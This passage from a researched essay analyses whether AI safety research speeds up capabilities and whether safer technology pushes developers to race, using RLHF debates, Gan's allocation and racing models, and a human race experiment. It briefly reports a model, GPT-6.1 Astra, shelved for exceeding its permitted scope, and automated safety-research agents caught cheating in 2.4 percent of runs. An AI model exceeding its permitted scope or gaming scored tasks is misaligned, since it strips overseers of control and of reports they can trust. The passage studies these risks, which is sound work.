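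The hardest number to find is *c*. Christiano pointed out that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. He believed Schulman would have moved to language models and found something equally good even without Christiano's involvement. The critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if safety researchers had warned him that it would help sell AI. RLHF teams at companies with no ties to this group would have been better evidence.

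Another commenter objected that if somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work can't have done much good either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. That is true, but it applies to the harm as well. If RLHF arrived a year early, safety researchers could build on it sooner, and companies could also sell products based on it sooner.

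Even on the critic's figures, RLHF brought powerful AI forward by only weeks. That supports Christiano's view that the spillover was small compared with the whole field's progress. But that is a large effect for one small team, and the effects of a few more such discoveries would add up.

### Reporting capability gains beside safety gains

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, warn that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire. They want safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, and they designed "X-Risk Sheets" to help authors analyse how a safety paper affects existential risk. A researcher who followed this advice would report how a method affected both a model's general capabilities and its safety.

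Suppose one method adds 10 points of safety and 1 of capability, while another adds 12 and 6. A paper that reported only safety would make the second look better. Reporting both shows that its 2 extra points of safety came with 5 extra points of capability. But the ratio of safety to capability can mislead on its own. A method that added half a point of safety and a hundredth of a point of capability would have a ratio of 50, compared with 10 and 2 for the others, but would barely improve safety.

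RLHF also shows that such a report could miss effects on investment. If RLHF mainly made models fit to sell, tests of knowledge and reasoning would have captured only a small part of that effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue similarly that accidents rarely have a single root cause, and they want researchers to consider competition, costs and an organisation's culture as well as direct failures. Anyone tracing how safety research advances capabilities would need to consider indirect factors as well.

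### When safety pays for itself

Some people think safety researchers should look for work that also improves capabilities, instead of avoiding it. An "alignment tax" is what a developer gives up by building a safe AI system instead of an unsafe one. The forum post *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the best outcome is a tax below zero, where the safe system is also more capable. Even companies that cared nothing about safety would then adopt the safety method to stay competitive, which would solve the problem of uneven adoption.

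The post grew out of a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70 percent disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to such work than they were.

RLHF is the post's main example because all the leading companies use it, probably for commercial reasons. Anthropic reported in 2022 that its safety training made models less capable if they had fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but made larger models more capable. According to the post, however, RLHF probably won't work for much more advanced AI.

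One commenter doubted that the alignment tax was negative. He expected that a model would become even more capable if the company told its raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm, so training for harmlessness would still sacrifice some capability. The authors replied that RLHF as companies actually use it improves both helpfulness and harmlessness. That can explain why companies adopt RLHF, but it doesn't show that they would keep the harmlessness training if they could easily separate it from the rest.

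A more serious objection is that, by one definition, a safety method has a negative tax if it makes AI more capable, even if it also brings dangerous AI closer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous superhuman AI would take ten years to build and a safe one twelve. A new safety method makes all AI research more productive and cuts a year from each. The dangerous system is now nine years away, and the safe one still takes two years longer. The authors agreed that capability gains are not good in themselves, and said they wanted methods that would steer companies towards safe systems.

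As AI takes over more research, safety work may advance capabilities most by making systems reliable enough to use. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that alignment problems may hold back capabilities, because developers can't make good use of an uncontrollable system in automated research. Fixing GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its permitted scope, for example, could let customers, and possibly OpenAI's own researchers, use a model that OpenAI has shelved. Developers may then give up some of the safety gain by choosing to go faster, but that is a separate problem.

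### Automated safety researchers

AI systems can now do some safety research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small AI models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to users' tricks. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on several safety benchmarks, and the agents shared their findings and tried again.

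The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

*share achieved = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).*

The program combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent couldn't win by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring another. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

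Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. But five agents cost only $960 for the full 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each and not counting the chips they trained on, while one person cost $1,200 for eight hours at $150 an hour.

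None of this measures how much safety methods also advance capabilities, because the check on general ability only looked for losses. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly lowered a model's scores in knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but a method that raised those scores could pass.

The agents themselves may be the more important spillover. They search the literature, run an experiment, read the score and try again, and a developer could presumably give them a mathematics or programming benchmark instead. This is an inference, but Chen and colleagues published their code, so it would be easy to try.

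Such agents might even help capabilities more than safety, because capability research has plenty of measurable goals while the hardest safety problems may have none. Chen and colleagues chose faults with public benchmarks because success was easy to measure, and they contrast these with harder problems, such as finding out what a model knows but does not reveal. The agents also need monitoring, since monitors detected cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs.

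As with RLHF, how much this study advances capabilities depends on what companies would have done without it. Anthropic hardly needed it to think of using agents for capabilities research, since its models were already doing much of its internal research in August 2026. A company with less experience might learn more from the published code.

### What a regulator loses by not knowing

In both cases, the size of the spillover is a guess. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes a figure and works out what a regulator would lose by not knowing whether the spillover exists. At full speed, the company in his model puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers. The regulator can move some of this computing power to safety, but may not reduce the services customers would have received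 during takeoff by more than 11.5 percent, or delay any capability by more than a year.

Gan considers 13 versions of how safety research might work. In some it is less productive, or its findings are less useful for stronger models. In three it also advances capabilities, and each unit of computing power spent on safety then does as much for capabilities as a fifth of a unit spent on them directly:

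*effective capability research = capability share + 0.2 × safety share.*

The source of the extra computing power therefore matters. Moving 10 percentage points from customers to safety adds the equivalent of 2 points of capability research. Moving the same 10 points from capability research results in a net loss of 8, so progress slows despite the spillover.

The regulator must choose a fixed rule before learning which version is true. Gan measures each rule's "regret", or how much riskier it is than the best rule for the true version, and picks the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. If customers can use all the computing power that capability research no longer needs after takeoff, this rule leaves capability research at 50 percent and raises safety to 14.5 percent, taking the increase from the customers' share.

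With that rule in place, regret is zero in all ten versions without spillover. It is much larger in two of the three with spillover:

| How safety research works | Risk under the rule, no spillover | Risk under the rule, with spillover | Regret with spillover | Risk if the regulator had known of the spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.05% | 58.68% | 5.44 points | 53.24% |
| Safety gains grow with total computing power | 35.23% | 36.18% | 5.90 points | 30.28% |

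Only 0.63 of the 5.44 points of regret is harm from spillover under the same rule, the difference between 58.05 and 58.68 percent. By Gan's formula, the spillover ends an 18-month takeoff about six days early. The rest of the regret is a missed opportunity. Customers lose less from safety work when it also brings them better models sooner, so a regulator who knew about the spillover could have required more safety work. The last column subtracts regret from risk to give the risk under an informed regulator, which is lower than in a world without spillover.

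This is another form of the negative alignment tax, and it assumes that lost services are what limits the regulator. A government short of time to pass laws or train inspectors would gain less from cheaper safety research. Gan again assumes that the danger ends with takeoff, and his figure of one fifth is not an estimate. He notes elsewhere that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, so the other half of the comparison is uncertain too.

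The result supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's concern with the balance between safety and capabilities. In the model, finding out for certain whether spillover exists would cut the worst regret from 5.90 points to zero, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

Companies don't yet keep the records needed to measure how far safety research advances capabilities. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its research computing in one week of 2026, based on staff's best efforts to label their work. If a fifth of that work also advanced capabilities, his formula implies that it would shorten an 18-month takeoff by about two days. That fits Christiano's argument that a small group contributes a small share of progress, but the computing power used to develop an idea is a poor guide to its value. RLHF, for example, probably mattered more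 than its inventors' use of computing power would suggest.

### A month lost in a short takeoff

A safety discovery that speeds up capabilities would shorten a fast takeoff by less time than a slow one, because other researchers would have less time to learn of it and use it. Assuming that it saves a month in both cases would therefore overstate the harm of spillover in a fast takeoff, since a month is 11 percent of a 9-month takeoff and 3 percent of a 36-month one.

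Suppose someone makes a discovery on the first day of takeoff. After a delay, developers adopt it and all their remaining progress becomes 5 percent faster. (The numbers are invented.)

| Delay before developers use it | Time removed from a 9-month takeoff | Time removed from a 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4 months (4.2%) | 1.7 months (4.6%) |
| 6 months | 0.1 months (1.6%) | 1.4 months (4.0%) |
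| 12 months | None | 1.1 months (3.2%) |

Takeoff speed barely changes the share lost when the delay is one month, but with longer delays the spillover is clearly smaller in the fast takeoff. Automated researchers could greatly shorten the delay, since Chen and colleagues' agents searched the web before each new proposal and shared working code. A company's own agents might use a discovery within hours, while a rival might have to wait for someone to publish it.

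The safety benefit has to spread in the same way, so a short takeoff limits the good a discovery does as well as the harm. But the capability gain may spread faster, because a company has a commercial reason to adopt a more useful training method immediately and may put off a safety check that only slows it down. A fast takeoff could then leave enough time for the capability gain to spread but not the safety gain. Methods that deliver both together, as RLHF does, avoid this problem.

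How much lost time matters also depends on how people would have used it. Christiano thought losing a week mattered little in 2018, when few people were working to reduce the risk. During takeoff, researchers could use that week to study much more advanced systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, each generation of AI can help with safety research for only half as long before a stronger one replaces it.

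Even so, a lost month may do less harm in a shorter takeoff. Gan's figures imply that a month's delay lowers cumulative hazard by a net 0.082 in an 18-month takeoff but only 0.046 in a 9-month one. If losing a month raises it by roughly as much, the harm is a little over half as large in the faster takeoff, even though the month is twice as large a share of that takeoff.

When safety research advances capabilities before takeoff, it mostly affects when takeoff begins, and may even make takeoff more gradual if the hardware-overhang argument is right. During takeoff, the harm from this spillover probably shrinks as takeoff gets faster, as long as discoveries take months to spread. If AI agents can use discoveries immediately, the speed of takeoff matters much less. This is an inference from the calculations above, and it could be wrong if companies adopt the capability gains from safety research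 much faster than the safety gains.

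## Whether safer technology makes developers race faster

Capability spillover can speed up AI even if no developer wants to go faster. But developers may also choose to go faster because the technology has become safer, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. The racing offset is the share of a safety gain lost in this way:

*racing offset = (risk after developers respond − risk at unchanged speed) ÷ (old risk − risk at unchanged speed).*

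Suppose, with invented numbers, that new research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent if developers kept the same pace. If they go faster and the risk ends up at 13 percent, the speedup has offset 30 percent of the reduction, and the research has still helped. The research does harm only if the offset is above 100 percent, which here means a final risk above 20 percent. Nobody has measured the offset for AI, so the evidence comes from economic models and one experiment.

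### Cheaper computing and subsidies

Much of this work follows *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Gan credits it with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's reasons to be careful.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, add the price of computing power. Each company in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance. If there is a disaster, nobody wins and every company pays a cost. The odds that a company avoids causing one are

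*odds = A × (safety computing)^α ÷ (performance)^θ,*

and its performance is *B* × (performance computing)^β. The exponents α and β say how much more computing power helps with safety and with performance, and θ says how much harder a more capable system is to make safe.

When the companies are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both one half and a company doubles its computing power for both purposes. If θ is 2, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29 percent, which would lower an 80 percent chance (odds of 4 to 1) to about 74 percent. If θ is one half, the odds rise by 19 percent, which would raise the same 80 percent chance to about 83 percent. Safety research that lowers θ below α/β could therefore make cheaper computing reduce the risk of a disaster instead of increasing it.

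A government might prefer to subsidise only one company. Jensen and colleagues find that a very large subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can be careful without falling behind. A small subsidy can do harm, because the race is still close and the company puts some of the extra computing power into performance rather than safety. Even a very large subsidy may fail if companies value faster progress for its own sake, since companies in the model benefit only from winning.

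It is also often safer to subsidise the less cautious of two companies, meaning the one that thinks a disaster would harm it less. This is because a reckless company cuts corners to catch up when it falls behind, while a cautious one mostly doesn't. But if only the winner can cause a disaster and the less cautious company thinks safety is trivially easy, the more cautious company should get the subsidy.

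Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, but did not prove them. The companies in the model also choose only once, at the same time, so it does not represent takeoff speed.

### Why companies hurry in Gan's model

Gan's model of competing companies does include a takeoff, and its numbers can be used to calculate the offset. It uses the hazard formula from his work on risk ceilings, in which companies face danger from the models they have already deployed (state hazard) and from each step up in capability (step hazard), and safety knowledge reduces both.

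In the baseline, a year of safety research using 5 percent of a company's computing power cuts all later danger by about 64 percent. As before, the value of one more month of delay is the cumulative hazard it removes minus the danger from the extra exposure.

Three companies each choose how much of their computing power to put into capability research. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one of them wins an extra prize for commercial leadership. Each month of lead raises a company's odds against a rival by about 8 percent, so a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5. The companies settle at the speed where

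*value of a month = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.*

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, κ is how strongly a lead affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month.

Suppose one of three companies considers slowing down by a month while its rivals carry on. The lower risk of catastrophe raises its expected payoff by 2.75 percent, but it loses 0.25 percent because its profits arrive later and another 2.5 percent because a rival is more likely to win the prize. The gain and losses cancel out, so the company stays at its current speed. If all three slowed down together, the safety benefit to each would be three times as large, and each would lose only the 0.25 percent from delayed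 profits because its chance of winning would not change.

A rule that bound all three would therefore slow them enormously:

| What companies take into account | Share of computing power in capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The prize, and only their own losses | 50% | 75% |
| The prize, and the full danger from their own research | 3.1% | 33% |
| No prize for speed, and only their own losses | 0.33% | 12% |
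| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

Under the common rule, takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18, and capability research almost stops. Governments would find this rule hard to enforce and even harder to defend. If they would accept a delay of at most a year, the best common rule leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

The 50 percent in the first row is an assumption: Gan chose κ so that racing companies would put half of their computing power into research. He took the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project's worked example. He also tries 25 percent, based on the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of the chance of AI takeover by 2100. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are lower still, at 5 to 10 percent.

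### How much of the safety gain is lost

Suppose each month of safety research produces 25 percent more safety knowledge. If the companies kept their research share at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they raise that share to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent and about a quarter of the gain is lost. The faster race also shortens an 18-month takeoff by a little over a month, according to Gan's formula for arrival dates.

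| Productivity of safety research, relative to baseline | Risk if companies kept to 50% research | Research share they choose | Risk after they respond | Racing offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.7% | 95% | 89.1% | |
| 1 | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% | |
| 1.25 | 63.0% | 61% | 66.1% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 51.1% | 78% | 59.1% | 34% |
| 2 | 31.6% | 95% | 44.0% | 29% |

With every improvement from the baseline, companies race faster but the risk still falls, so the research still helps overall. The offset from faster racing stops growing at the bottom of the table because safety takes a fixed 5 percent of companies' computing power, so they can put at most 95 percent into capability research. At that limit, none is left for customers.

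The first row is more surprising, because companies also race as fast as they can when safety research is a quarter less productive than in the baseline. Researchers learn so little from an extra month that waiting isn't worth the lost ground. As their productivity rises towards the baseline, waiting becomes worthwhile and companies slow down, which adds to the safety gain. Above the baseline, another month of research has less danger left to remove, so companies speed up again. Even in this model, therefore, safer technology makes developers race faster only when safety research is already strong enough that hurrying seems to add little danger.

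If faster racing offsets a quarter or a third of a measure's safety benefit, that can't make the measure harmful by itself, but it can if the measure also does other harm. If a research programme cuts the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points at unchanged speed but adds 3 points through false reassurance, its net benefit is 1 point. A 25 percent offset cancels that benefit, and a larger one makes the programme harmful.

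False reassurance can also cause racing directly, because companies respond to the danger they perceive. Suppose all three companies think safety research has become 25 percent more productive when it hasn't improved. They would raise their research share to 61 percent, and the true risk would rise from 75 to about 77 percent. This is a rough estimate from Gan's other results. Safety research would actually need to become about 5 percent more productive to cancel out the extra speed. Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability could encourage this mistake.

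Gan's companies adjust their speed gradually, so the offset differs from the release-threshold problem, in which a small improvement from research can suddenly lead a company to release a system it was holding back. His model also doesn't let companies race by cutting safety work. Each company's safety share is fixed because serving customers earns nothing in the model, so a company free to choose would move that computing power into safety. Real companies need the revenue, so they might put less into safety once they thought the technology was safe enough. The offset would then be larger than Gan's estimates.

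### What the White House Accord changes

Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord of September 2026, whose audits and controls set no limit on speed. He concludes that the agreement won't slow the race, since each company would still gain just as much from a lead.

Audits could still reduce the danger if they made companies do more safety work. Gan raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. The companies respond by putting the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. Interpolating between his other results suggests that it would have fallen to about 46 percent if they had kept capability research at 50 percent, so the added research again cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

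By this account the Accord helps, but much less than a limit on speed would. Whether it helps in practice depends on whether the audits change anything, and Gan doesn't model them. A fivefold increase in safety work is also a generous guess for a voluntary agreement. Writing the four layers of controls into law, as the Accord allows, would bind the companies to the audits but still let each choose its own pace.

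A voluntary promise to go slowly would not last in the model either, because each company would gain by breaking it. If one company kept its promise anyway and cut its capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as a common rule would achieve.

In Gan's model, rivals sometimes slow down when one company does, although METR and Anthropic have both worried that reckless companies would rush ahead. When one of three companies slows slightly, the other two slow too if the prize is worth more than three times the value each company would have without it, and they speed up if it is worth less. In his baseline the ratio is exactly three, so a small slowdown has no effect on them. Nobody knows the real ratio, so we can't tell from the model whether one company's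 restraint would lead the others to slow down or speed up.

### When moving computing power to safety raises the risk

More safety research does increase the danger in one case in Gan's work, which comes from the paper on how a company should divide its computing power and involves no race. If safety researchers learn nothing and using the current models is dangerous, moving computing power from capability research to safety raises the risk of catastrophe. The company takes longer to get through takeoff, so people are exposed to dangerous models for longer, without anyone learning more about how to control them.

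Suppose models in use carry a constant 1 percent risk of catastrophe each month, a figure invented for this example. According to Gan, a company that halves its capability research takes 22.1 months to complete takeoff instead of 18. If the computing power it frees goes into useless safety research, the chance of a catastrophe from models in use rises from 16.5 to 19.8 percent. The danger from training stronger models doesn't change, because the company still takes the same steps.

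The effect on risk depends on where the computing power comes from. If the company had taken it from customers, takeoff would still have lasted 18 months, and the useless research would have made no difference to the risk. Slowing capability research also couldn't raise the risk if all the danger came from training stronger models rather than from using them.

At the allocation Gan tests, moving computing power from capability research to safety lowers the risk even when safety research is only a tenth as productive as in his baseline. The move does harm when productivity is zero, so the effect must reverse somewhere between zero and a tenth. Once productivity falls to 16 percent of the baseline, it becomes better to take the computing power from customers than from capability research.

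The baseline productivity could be wrong by a factor of ten. Gan fitted it to the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, and he treats that cut as the effect of a year's pause. Research that works well on today's models may also achieve little on much stronger ones. But this case arises only if the research achieves almost nothing, and people who expect that have little reason to fund it anyway.

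The result applies to a lasting change in how a company divides its computing power. A temporary halt can work differently because chips keep accumulating during it, so the company later passes through the dangerous stages more quickly. An early pause can therefore lower the risk even if nobody learns anything in the meantime. This is the hardware overhang again, but here the sudden progress helps because, in the model, the danger ends when takeoff ends.

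### Safety progress as a reason to wait

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about faster safety progress in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies choose how quickly to advance while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Nothing goes wrong while both stay below the threshold. Once either company passes it, both risk a shared disaster, which becomes more likely the further the leader is above the threshold.

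Whether the companies race or pace themselves depends on the risk of disaster, how fast the threshold rises, and how much they earn along the way. The only stable outcome is racing when these are low and pacing when they are high. At intermediate levels, the companies may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

Safety research could therefore encourage or discourage racing. Research that makes it less dangerous to exceed the threshold lowers the risk of disaster and encourages racing, which resembles Gan's offset. Research that makes the threshold rise faster discourages racing, because companies give up less speed by staying within it. Suppose a company could advance by 3 units a month but the threshold rises by only 1. The company must give up two-thirds of its speed to stay safe. If safety research doubles the rate at which the threshold rises, the company gives up only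 a third.

The two models differ because Fudenberg and Koh assume that some level of capability is completely safe, whereas Gan assumes that every level carries some danger. A safe level gives a company a natural place to stop. Regulators could also enforce it as a limit if testers could find it, but METR's trouble measuring the most capable AI models it has tested suggests that testers often couldn't.

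In the invented example, if takeoff were twice as fast, the company could advance by 6 units a month while the threshold still rose by 1. The company would have to give up five-sixths of its speed to stay safe, so racing would be more tempting. This is an inference, and it fails if AI systems speed up safety research as much as everything else.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their internal models' capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. A fixed delay hides more progress in a fast takeoff, since two months is 22 percent of a nine-month takeoff but 6 percent of a 36-month one. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier model, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in which making companies' capabilities public usually reduces risk, except in a fierce race that a company can almost guarantee winning by cutting corners.

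Gan examines a much stronger form of openness, in which every company publishes all its capability research immediately. In the model, no company can then get ahead or gain by hurrying, so they slow down as much as they would under a common rule. McCandlish raised the opposite worry about METR's report, that publishing methods helps others go faster. Gan's result depends on complete and immediate publication. If companies published late or kept some research private, they could again gain from a lead, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

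The number of companies matters as well. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, models a race in which companies decide once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. By Gan's account, they find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts it towards speed. In Gan's own model, each new company brings its own computing power:

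| Companies in the race | Capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

On these figures, a costly safety rule that drove one of three companies out of the market would slow the other two and lower the risk. That counts against the worry that strict regulation would make the remaining companies less careful, though the model leaves out any influence they might gain over their regulators.

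### A race between people

In all these models, companies calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to run a company in a technological race. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps. If both chose safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 points, worth £2,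 and players who tied split the prize.

Unsafe choices increased the risk that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything, but players who lost the race didn't face this risk. A winner who had always chosen the unsafe option faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent risk, depending on the group. Choosing it half the time halved the risk.

The maximum risk changes which choice pays best. These are a player's expected earnings over nine rounds, the average length implied by the rules, if both players stick to one choice throughout:

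| Maximum risk | Safe, against a safe rival | Unsafe, against a safe rival | Safe, against an unsafe rival | Unsafe, against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the risk is 60 or 90 percent, the best response to a safe rival is to be safe too, but at 10 percent it is better to be unsafe whatever the rival does. If people behaved like the companies in the models, safer technology should have made them much more reckless.

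Safer technology made participants only slightly more likely to choose the unsafe option. From the second round on, they chose it 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The average player therefore built up a setback risk of about 33 percent in the 60 percent group and 6.4 percent in the 10 percent group. If the 10 percent group had chosen the unsafe option only as often as the 60 percent group, its risk would have been 5.6 percent. By this calculation, the extra unsafe choices cancelled only about 3 percent of the safety gain.

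Even that small response may not be real. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned only the comparison between 60 and 90 percent, which showed no difference. They added the 10 percent group months later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. When the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the effect of the maximum risk was no longer statistically significant.

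A rival's behaviour mattered more. A participant's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just done so, allowing for the participant's own last choice and position in the race. The paper's title emphasises falling behind, but the evidence for that is weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe if both had chosen safe in the previous round, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. For players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimates point the other way. The researchers looked for these patterns only after finding nothing in their planned comparisons, and they warn against treating them as causes.

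The experiment suggests that a safety measure may affect racing more by changing what rivals see each other do than by changing the level of danger. But a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The stakes were also only a few pounds, and the players had no boards, investors or regulators. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how AI companies would respond to safer technology, though it gives reason to doubt that they would respond as precisely as Gan assumes.

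### Racing in a short takeoff

Gan does test how the length of takeoff affects racing. For each length, he sets the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if companies put half of their computing power into capability research. He then keeps the value of a month's lead the same and lets the companies choose:

| Length of takeoff at 50% research | Research share companies choose | Actual length | Chance of catastrophe | Chance under a common rule |
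|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7.0 months | 77% | 9.8% |
| 12 months | 95% | 9.4 months | 79% | 7.9% |
| 18 months | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% | 5.8% |
| 24 months | 37% | 26.0 months | 70% | 4.8% |
| 36 months | 33% | 39.2 months | 66% | 3.8% |

Companies race harder in a short takeoff because waiting does less good. As in Gan's comparison of delays, researchers learn about as much in a month of a short takeoff as in a month of a longer one, but each month of exposure is more dangerous. In a nine-month takeoff at 50 percent research, a month's delay reduces the danger too little to make up for falling behind competitors.

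This result depends on holding the value of a lead fixed. Gan also tries adjusting that value so that companies always choose 50 percent research, which by construction removes the effect of takeoff length. This works for takeoffs of 18 months or more, but for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no value makes companies choose 50 percent research. Holding the value fixed seems more realistic and may understate the effect of takeoff length. A one-month lead is a larger lead in capability when takeoff is fast, so customers might care about it more.

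Gan doesn't report the racing offset for different lengths of takeoff, but his table implies that it should be smallest when takeoff is very fast, even though the race is then at its worst. In takeoffs of 9 or 12 months, companies already put all the resources they don't use for safety into capability research, so more productive safety research can't make them go any faster. In takeoffs of 18 months or more, they have room to speed up, which can cancel part of the safety gain. Real companies would probably still have customers to serve even in a fast takeoff, which would leave them some room to speed up, and they could also go faster by skipping tests.

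Moving computing power to useless safety research is probably more dangerous in a faster takeoff, because each extra month of exposure is worse. This is also an inference, since Gan doesn't recalculate the case for other takeoff lengths.

Faster takeoffs therefore come with stronger incentives to race. Gan's model shows this directly, though only with assumed numbers and a fixed value for a lead. The racing offset, which is the part of the harm that safety research itself causes, probably shrinks in the fastest takeoffs. No source shows this, but it is an inference from the fact that companies in the model have no computing power left to speed up with.
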